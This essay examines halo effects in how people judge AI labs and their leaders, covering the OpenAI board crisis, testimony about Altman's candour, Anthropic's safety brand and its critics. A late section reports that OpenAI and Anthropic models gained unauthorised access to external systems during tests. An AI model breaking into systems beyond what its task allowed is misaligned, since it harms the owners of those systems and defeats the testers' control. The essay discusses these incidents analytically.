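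Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026) reports Murati's testimony that OpenAI "was at catastrophic risk of falling apart". Microsoft's offer of jobs made it easy for employees to carry out their threat to leave, and once most had signed the letter, staying would have looked riskier.

The board's silence also mattered. Staff had one sentence from the directors, while Lightcap's memo had ruled out malfeasance. A worried employee probably read the memo as clearing Altman, though it didn't contradict the board, since a "breakdown in communication" is roughly what happens when a chief executive isn't candid. McCauley testified that directors had also heard reports of Altman and Brockman phoning employees to describe "an evil coup" (The Mendocino Voice, 2026).

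The signatures on the letter are very weak evidence that staff thought Altman honest, and the strongest reason to think so is that Murati and Sutskever both signed. Murati testified that Altman was at times deceptive with her and others, but she wanted him to stay and had pressed the directors for a fuller justification. Sutskever had compiled a document on Altman's alleged dishonesty before the firing, but signed the letter three days after it. Suppose that 95% of staff who thought Altman honest would have signed, and 90% of those who doubted it. Each signature would then raise the odds that the signatory thought him honest by only about 6%.

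A halo may still have influenced employees who knew less. To find out, we'd need private messages from that weekend about the candour charge, or evidence that staff with no shares and good job offers elsewhere were just as keen to sign. Without such evidence, we can explain the revolt by money, fear and the board's silence alone.

### Was Altman candid with the board?

The new board commissioned the law firm WilmerHale to review the firing. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the lawyers examined more than 30,000 documents and conducted dozens of interviews. They concluded that the old board had acted within its discretion but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". Bret Taylor, the new chair, said that the old board had acted in good faith and that a breakdown of trust had led to the firing, according to OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors*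 (2024). He added that the old board's concerns had not been about product safety, finances or statements to customers.

OpenAI did not publish the full report. The summary doesn't settle whether Altman was candid with the board, because trust can break down when a chief executive misleads directors or when directors misunderstand an honest one. Taylor and Larry Summers, the directors who oversaw the review, had joined the board as part of the deal that brought Altman back.

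Toner gave examples in a May 2024 podcast interview. She said the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, that Altman had not disclosed his ownership of OpenAI's startup fund, and that he had several times given directors inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Taylor replied that he was disappointed she was still revisiting these issues, and cited the review. He and Summers later wrote that ChatGPT was a research project built on a model that had been available for over eight months. This explains why OpenAI might have thought the launch too minor to tell the board about, but it isn't a denial that Altman failed to tell them.

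In June 2025 two watchdog groups, the Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project, published *The OpenAI Files*, a collection of concerns about the company's leadership and governance. It is a useful index, but most of its material was already public, so a reader who treats it as new evidence against Altman is counting the testimony in the original reports twice.

Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (2026) says that the magazine's April 2026 investigation drew on memos compiled by Sutskever and by Dario Amodei, who left OpenAI to co-found Anthropic. The magazine described them as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations". After someone threw a Molotov cocktail at his home, Altman called the article "incendiary" in a statement, TheWrap reported. He also admitted in the statement to being "conflict-averse" and to mishandling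 the old board, according to The Decoder. A manager who avoids conflict could tell different people what each wants to hear without planning to deceive them.

Weeks later, several of the people involved testified under oath in a lawsuit brought by Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now owns a competitor. Musk had sued the company, Altman and Brockman for allegedly abandoning its charitable mission. Sutskever told the court he had spent about a year gathering evidence of a "consistent pattern of lying" by Altman, which he compiled in a 52-page document. Murati described Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person". McCauley said the directors had "real doubts" about whether they could trust what Altman told them. Shivon Zilis, another former director, testified that the board had "voiced extreme concern" that ChatGPT was released without any communication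 with the board, which supports part of Toner's account.

Most of these witnesses have reasons to be unfriendly. Murati and Sutskever run rival AI companies, Toner and McCauley lost their seats, and Zilis works for Musk and is the mother of four of his children. Sutskever said in a 2025 deposition that most of the screenshots in his document came from Murati, so their accounts are not independent. But he estimated his stake in OpenAI at about $7 billion, which gave him a large financial reason not to damage the company. His document also predates the firing, so hindsight can't have shaped it.

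Altman answered that there had been "misunderstandings" and testified, "I was not trying to deceive the board" (Wang, 2026, *Musk v. Altman live updates*). He was denying intent, but the board had accused him of not being consistently candid, and an executive can fail at that through carelessness or a habit of avoiding awkward conversations. The testimony supports the board's charge fairly well, but is weaker support for Sutskever's charge of lying, because proving a lie requires knowing what Altman believed when he spoke.

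Altman won the trial of Musk's claims, but the verdict did not settle whether he had been candid. *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (Axios, 2026) described the central fight as whether either man could be trusted to put safety ahead of money and control. Musk's lawyer opened his cross-examination by asking Altman, "Are you completely trustworthy?" Such a question could lead jurors to form a general impression of him and apply it to everything else. On 18 May 2026, after two hours of deliberation, the jury found that Musk had sued too late, and it did not rule on the merits (Fortune, 2026). The jury's role was advisory, but the judge accepted its verdict and dismissed the claims, according to DW, and Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal.

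### A missed review and an unsafe model

According to *Under Threat of Perjury* (Dupré, 2026), Murati also testified that Altman had falsely told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to bypass the company's internal safety board. The Wall Street Journal had reported in 2025 that when Murati checked with the company's top lawyer, he said he had given no such clearance. Her allegation is better evidence than a general complaint about Altman's character because it concerns a single statement that someone could check.

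Musk's lawyers identified the model as GPT-4 Turbo. If Murati is right, the safety board had less chance to catch a problem with the model, but the model may not have had one. David Schizer, a governance expert whom Musk's side paid $1,500 an hour, said a nonprofit board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. He had been told to assume the conduct occurred, so his testimony isn't evidence that it did, but he was right to judge the conduct separately from the model's safety.

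The same distinction applies to the WilmerHale review, which found that safety concerns did not prompt the firing. That finding is about the directors' motives and doesn't show that GPT-4 Turbo was safe, because a model can be dangerous without the directors knowing. Judging its safety would require test results and evidence of what happened when people used it.

### Did safety advocates mistake lab leaders for allies?

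Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist active in EA, has argued that safety advocates trusted the leaders of AI labs because they seemed to be allies. Altman sounded like an ally in May 2023, when he signed a public statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Alexander counted Altman's endorsement of AI safety among EA's achievements, along with OpenAI's promise to devote 20% of its resources to controlling future superintelligent AI. By the end of 2024, OpenAI had disbanded the team responsible for that work and a second team that studied the risks of human-level AI. Rosie Campbell, who worked on the second team, testified that OpenAI's mission would be hard to achieve without such work.

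Miller's explanation resembles MacAskill's admission after FTX that he had trusted people because they were on the "EA team". Believing that AI is dangerous is some evidence that a person will be careful with it, but weak evidence that they will keep an expensive promise when competitors are catching up.

However, the board's history counts against the strongest version of his claim. In 2017 the EA-aligned grant-maker Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million and got a board seat as part of the deal, which suggests that it wanted some oversight as well as goodwill. McCauley testified that she was only "cautiously optimistic" when she joined in 2018. The two directors with the deepest EA ties both voted to fire Altman. Advocates who worked with the labs may have doubted the labs' leaders but thought that influence from inside was better than none, which could be a bad strategy without being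 a halo effect.

### Did FTX and OpenAI teach opposite lessons?

Alexander returned to both scandals in *Against Learning From Dramatic Events* (2024). After FTX, he wrote, people told effective altruists to call out a deceptive chief executive quickly, even without conclusive proof, and to insist on strong boards. After OpenAI, they were told never to accuse a chief executive without such proof, and that strong boards are dangerous. They also learned from FTX to keep quiet in a scandal until they had a good lawyer, and from OpenAI to get their story out at once. He thought a movement that reacts fully to each disaster will swing from one mistake to the other, and recommended changing your mind only a little after any single event.

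He is right about questions of how often something happens. Someone who knows of 100 celebrated founders, five of them frauds, should put the rate at about 5%. One more fraud raises it to 6 in 101, or about 5.9%, no matter how much press coverage it gets.

But the crisis also taught people about a kind of institution they had seldom seen tested. Before November 2023 it was unclear whether a nonprofit board could dismiss the head of a company worth tens of billions of dollars against the wishes of its staff and its main investor. The board had the legal power to do so but gave in within five days. Even one such case is a good reason to doubt similar arrangements elsewhere.

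The lessons of the Bankman-Fried and OpenAI cases also conflict less than Alexander suggests. Suspicion justifies asking questions in private and starting to keep records, but a public firing requires evidence that the board is ready to show the people it must persuade. Nobody asked enough questions about Bankman-Fried. OpenAI's directors had 52 pages from Sutskever but gave the staff only one sentence of explanation.

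## Does a reputation for safety change how an AI company's claims are judged?

Researchers can test for a halo effect with ordinary products by keeping the product the same and changing only what people know about the company, whereas they can't rerun the FTX or OpenAI affair with a less admired founder. Chernev and Blair (2015), in *Doing Well by Doing Good*, gave 56 people at an executive seminar the same red wine in unmarked cups. Half of them also read that the winery gave 10% of its sales revenue to the American Heart Association. That half rated the taste at 5.07 on a nine-point scale, compared with 4.36 for the rest. Because both groups drank the same wine, the difference looks like a halo effect, although groups of 28 are too small to estimate its size precisely. The effect was strong among people who said they knew little about wine and absent among self-described experts.

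The effect depended on why people thought the company was being generous. In another experiment, 236 people judged before-and-after photographs of a hair-loss treatment. The company's charitable giving raised their ratings from 4.70 to 5.08 on a seven-point scale if they had first thought about companies that give for moral reasons. It made no reliable difference if they had first thought about companies that give for publicity. With a tooth whitener, donations raised ratings when an independent news organisation reported them, but not when the company advertised them itself.

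These gifts went to unrelated causes, whereas a reputation for safety is about the product itself. Chernev and Blair did not test that case but suspected that the effect might reverse, because people may assume that a virtuous product performs worse. A cautious AI lab could then seem safer but less capable. *Consumer Perceptions of Corporate Social Responsibility* is closer to the question of trust. In its two studies, people who learned of one kind of good conduct, such as recycling, thought better of the company's conduct in other areas they knew little about. Someone who knows that a lab publishes safety research might similarly assume that it keeps its AI agents under control.

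A good reputation may also reduce a company's punishment. *Crime, Punishment and the Value of Corporate Social Responsibility* (Hong, Kubik and colleagues, 2019) compared the penalties in 131 cases where US authorities punished companies for bribing foreign officials with each company's score on about 60 social, environmental and governance indicators. For the same revenue from bribes, one extra point was associated with a penalty about 30% (or $6.6 million) lower.

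Respectable companies' bribes may be less outrageous. To account for this, Hong and colleagues used only the part of each company's score predicted by the length of its home state's legal code. They assumed that long codes make local companies behave better but don't affect bribery by foreign subsidiaries. The estimate then rose to 65%, or $14.3 million. They attribute the increase to noise in the original scores, but long legal codes could also be associated with low penalties for some other reason.

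In an earlier version of the study, *Crime, Punishment and the Halo Effect of Corporate Social Responsibility* (2015), Hong and Liskovich concluded that prosecutors probably had a halo bias. The 2019 version adds the possibility that prosecutors settle for less because they expect a jury to like the company. In that case, the prosecutors would be reasoning soundly about the jurors' halo bias.

### Anthropic's safety brand

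Anthropic has a strong safety brand, meaning a public identity built on taking the risks of AI more seriously than competitors do. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that seven former OpenAI employees founded the company in 2021, mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders were too careless about safety and could not be trusted with such a powerful technology. Anthropic had a safety team before it had a product. Its prospectus warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and investors valued it at about $1.76 trillion by the end of its first day of trading in November 2026.

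Anthropic argues that if one company shows it can build AI carefully and still make money, its rivals will have to compete on safety too. It calls this the "race to the top" and gives it as its reason for building a technology it fears. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, says this works far better if the careful company is at the frontier.

The argument for Anthropic competing in AI succeeds only if Anthropic is more careful than its rivals, the rivals copy it, and the benefit exceeds the harm of adding another fast competitor. The founders' sincerity is decent evidence that Anthropic is careful, but weak evidence that Google or OpenAI will follow and hardly any evidence about the size of the harm. Someone who accepts the whole argument because Amodei seems to mean well has probably made a halo error.

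### What do the critics allege?

Critics within the AI safety community argued in 2025 that a "safety-first" company competing on capabilities brings dangerous AI closer, and that its safety research can't make up for the lost time. Zarkesh (2026), in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, reached a similar view after leaving Anthropic, where Zarkesh had led a research infrastructure team. Zarkesh blames Anthropic for advancing frontier AI, adding to the pressure on OpenAI and Google, and helping Chinese developers, who can train their own models on the outputs of stronger ones.

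CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, considers the strategy deeply flawed but thinks Anthropic has probably improved some competitors' safety practices, and notes that commercial success helps it influence policy. To weigh these effects, we'd need to know how fast other labs would have moved without Anthropic. The charge that Anthropic sped up AI development is about the results of its conduct, so it could be true even if nobody had trusted the company too much.

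Other critics focus on Anthropic's commitments. In February 2026 the company revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it will manage the risks of more powerful models, and dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. Amodei defends the change as necessary flexibility. Heidy Khlaaf, quoted in AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, says the company is dropping a "veneer of safety" that it had used for marketing. Comparing the two versions confirms that the policy changed, but it's harder to tell whether Anthropic had been insincere or had changed its mind.

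Some critics think Anthropic's board, and the trust that appoints some of its directors, are too weak to hold the company to its promises. After what happened at FTX and OpenAI, this concern deserves more attention than Amodei's character.

The clearest dispute about misplaced trust is over whether Anthropic promised to stay near the frontier of AI without accelerating it. Zarkesh recalls that this was once the company's strategy, and some safety advocates believed it was a commitment. Others reply that Anthropic gave at most the impression of a commitment, and that the advocates believed in it out of wishful thinking. If so, admirers mistook a strategy for a promise because they expected people like themselves to make one. But if Anthropic's leaders encouraged the belief in private, they misled the advocates, and a halo effect is not needed to explain the mistake.

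A commenter on *Dear Anthropic people, please don't release Claude* wrote that many newcomers to AI safety seemed to like Anthropic by default because of its association with EA. That would be a halo effect, but the comment is one person's impression of how other people felt.

### The MisAnthropic Statement

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, launched *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories conclude that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". They accuse Anthropic of racing to build AI that can improve itself while warning that such AI could escape human control. They also say that it weakened its safety pledges, lobbied for self-serving regulation, and "uses safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public".

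The complaints about pledges and lobbying allege bad conduct, while the complaint about branding also alleges that people trust Anthropic too much. In *‘Not a safe AI company’*, Constantin (2026) reports the center's claim that Anthropic presented self-improving AI to investors as a core advantage. If the prospectus supports this claim, it is good evidence of a gap between Anthropic's branding and its conduct, though a company could sincerely fear a technology and still expect to profit from it.

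The signatories include Steven Pinker, three winners of the Fields Medal in mathematics, and Geoffrey Miller, who had argued that safety advocates mistook lab leaders for allies. The founder of PauseAI and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible, both signed, presumably for different reasons. As with the OpenAI staff letter, we can't tell from a signature which of several claims the signatory had checked. A reader who believes the claim about lobbying because great mathematicians endorsed it is also making a halo error, in this case one that favours the critics.

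Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, argues that a company can be the best available and still not be good enough. Admirers go wrong when they hear that Anthropic is the safest lab and conclude that it is safe. Critics who show that it is unsafe can't conclude from this that it is worse than its rivals.

Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, signed the statement and made his own case the next day in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026). He said he was unsure whether it could be right to build superintelligence on the grounds that others would do it less safely, but he thought anyone who tried had a duty to do everything possible to change the circumstances that made it seem necessary.

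Soares gave an example of Amodei falling short. In September the journalist Anderson Cooper asked Amodei whether AI could kill all humans. By Soares's account, Amodei changed the subject to Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had recently resigned, and insisted that Coxon was not mainly worried about Anthropic. Coxon rejected this almost immediately. In a resignation thread, he had said of OpenAI and Anthropic, "Neither company is acting responsibly." Readers can check this charge about candour against the interview and the thread without judging Amodei's character.

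### Is Anthropic criticised more than it deserves?

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows think Anthropic is "the most likely company to get everyone killed". Their view resembles a horn effect, but it could also be a sound inference from the belief that the leading lab poses the greatest danger.

We can't infer a horn effect from the number of complaints about Anthropic, because critics can have other reasons to single it out. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, argues in *Anthropic delenda est* that it does the same harm as other AI companies and also popularises the idea that superintelligence can be safe in the right hands. Critics may also press Anthropic hardest because they think better of it. *Asks for Anthropic* rates it the best frontier lab on safety and addresses a list of demands to it because it was the most likely to listen.

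The way critics present their charges can encourage a negative halo effect. Some readers who accept that Anthropic has behaved badly still object to posts that pile up charges to lower trust in the company generally. They would prefer a few well-documented breaches of clear standards. This seems right, because "untrustworthy" is too broad a claim to check or act on. For example, someone could trust Anthropic's researchers to report a dangerous test result without trusting its lobbyists to write the law.

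### Amodei's list of sacrifices

In October 2026 Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, published nine reasons to wonder what kind of company Anthropic was. They included $500 billion in deals for computing power, the weakened safety policy, and a leaked draft bill that would have overridden significant parts of state AI law.

Amodei answered by listing things Anthropic had done for safety at a cost to its business. It had supported SB 53, a California AI law, when regulation was unpopular. It had put strict biological safeguards on its models, delayed a powerful model called Mythos, and refused to sell to companies based in China. He thought this record far outweighed Calvin's list, though he admitted some mistakes.

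This is a better reply than Scott Alexander's defence of EA by its malaria work, because the sacrifices concern AI safety and a company that cared only about publicity would avoid the largest ones. Suppose a sincere company would make a given sacrifice 80% of the time, and one that only wanted the reputation would make it 40% of the time. One sacrifice then doubles the odds that the company is sincere, and three independent ones multiply them by eight. But if a single motive, such as looking responsible before a stock-market listing, would lead a company to make all three, they are only slightly stronger evidence than one. Mowshowitz accepts that the sacrifices were substantial, but thinks other considerations forced Anthropic to make several of them.

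Even proof of sincerity wouldn't show that the draft bill was good. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, defended the bill itself. He said it turned ideas the company had publicly advocated into legislative language, and left out some of what the company would eventually like to see in law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, replied that anyone who circulates a bill is asking for what is in it, and that these terms were bad.

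### Can a company be too impressed by itself?

The discussion so far has covered how outsiders judge a company, but Thompson (2026), in *Anthropic's Safety Superpower*, considers how the company sees itself. Thompson argues that Anthropic's belief in its own commitment to safety gives it licence to favour its business aggressively and even to challenge the US government. Thompson has some sympathy for cynics who call the company's warnings marketing. Anthropic announced that Mythos was too dangerous to release publicly, then released a version with guardrails two months later. But Thompson argues that the company can be sincere and still use safety to justify what a more cynical company would do for money.

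Zarkesh, a former Anthropic insider, argues that believing Anthropic is more likely than its rivals to do good makes keeping it ahead look altruistic and compromises on safety easier to justify. In Zarkesh's account, the company also has a reason to think badly of OpenAI, because the more trustworthy its rivals are, the weaker its case for racing them. Zarkesh did not appreciate the extent of this "motivated reasoning" until after leaving.

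The letter is a self-diagnosis made in hindsight, after three months of conversations with people at other labs and elsewhere, so it has the same weakness as Todd's and MacAskill's reflections on FTX. It also describes something slightly different from a halo effect. Zarkesh's colleagues may have needed to judge OpenAI harshly to feel comfortable with their own work, and a general dislike of OpenAI could have resulted.

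Money is another possible explanation for outsiders' leniency. Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, both major funders of AI safety work, were early investors in Anthropic, and FTX later bought about $500 million of its shares. People who hope for a grant from one of these investors might soften their criticism whatever they think of the company. Yet Tallinn also co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which published *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026). Financial ties evidently did not prevent all criticism, but we can't count the people who kept quiet.

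### Two companies whose models broke out of tests

OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed similar failures in 2026, which allows a rough comparison. In July OpenAI said that, during testing, one of its models had broken into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to external systems in controlled evaluations. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* presents the two as part of one series of incidents.

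An admirer of Anthropic might treat its disclosure as openness and OpenAI's as proof of recklessness. Someone who dislikes Anthropic might see hypocrisy in the same facts. Judging both companies by the same standard means asking of each what the testers told the model to do, what the model broke into, how much damage it did, and how quickly the company noticed and told the victims.

A reader who would reject an explanation from OpenAI should reject the same explanation from Anthropic. Anthropic told Congress in a letter that its incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", and not as evidence of misaligned goals. It later walked the letter back, and Calvin counted it against the company. A misconfigured test can explain how a model reached an outside system, but not why the model broke in, unless it had reason to think the system was part of the exercise.

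Calvin's complaint was about the letter, so it doesn't show that he judged Anthropic's incidents more harshly than OpenAI's. Coxon, who had worked at both companies, condemned both equally, but for racing towards superintelligence rather than for these incidents. To find out whether the brand matters, researchers could show people the same incident report, with Anthropic's name on some copies and OpenAI's on the others. They would have to ask only about facts stated in the report, because readers could reasonably use a company's record to judge anything it left out.

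### What can separate grades tell us?

Grading a company on one criterion at a time should reduce the influence of a general impression. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, which has a Summer 2026 edition, grades companies separately in areas such as risk assessment and governance. If a company gets similar grades in every area, a halo effect is one possible reason. But a company with a large safety staff and a willing chief executive may really do better in most areas, a real correlation known as true halo. The grades may also be similar because reviewers use the same published policy as evidence in several areas.

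All of these would produce the same pattern of grades, and the pattern itself is uncertain because there are so few companies. With eight companies, an observed correlation of 0.7 between two areas is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about 0 to 0.94. Uneven grades don't rule out a halo effect. If a company deserves 80 for governance and 40 for risk assessment, and its reputation adds 10 points to each, it will still get uneven grades of 90 and 50.

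A better check would be to give each reviewer only one area, remove the companies' names, and compare the results with ordinary grades. This would be difficult, because reviewers can often recognise a lab by its policies. The institute's own campaign provides a rougher test. Its founder, Max Tegmark, and its president, Anthony Aguirre, both signed the November statement. If Anthropic's next grades fall in areas where its practices haven't changed, while rivals whose practices also haven't changed keep their grades, a horn effect would be a likely explanation.
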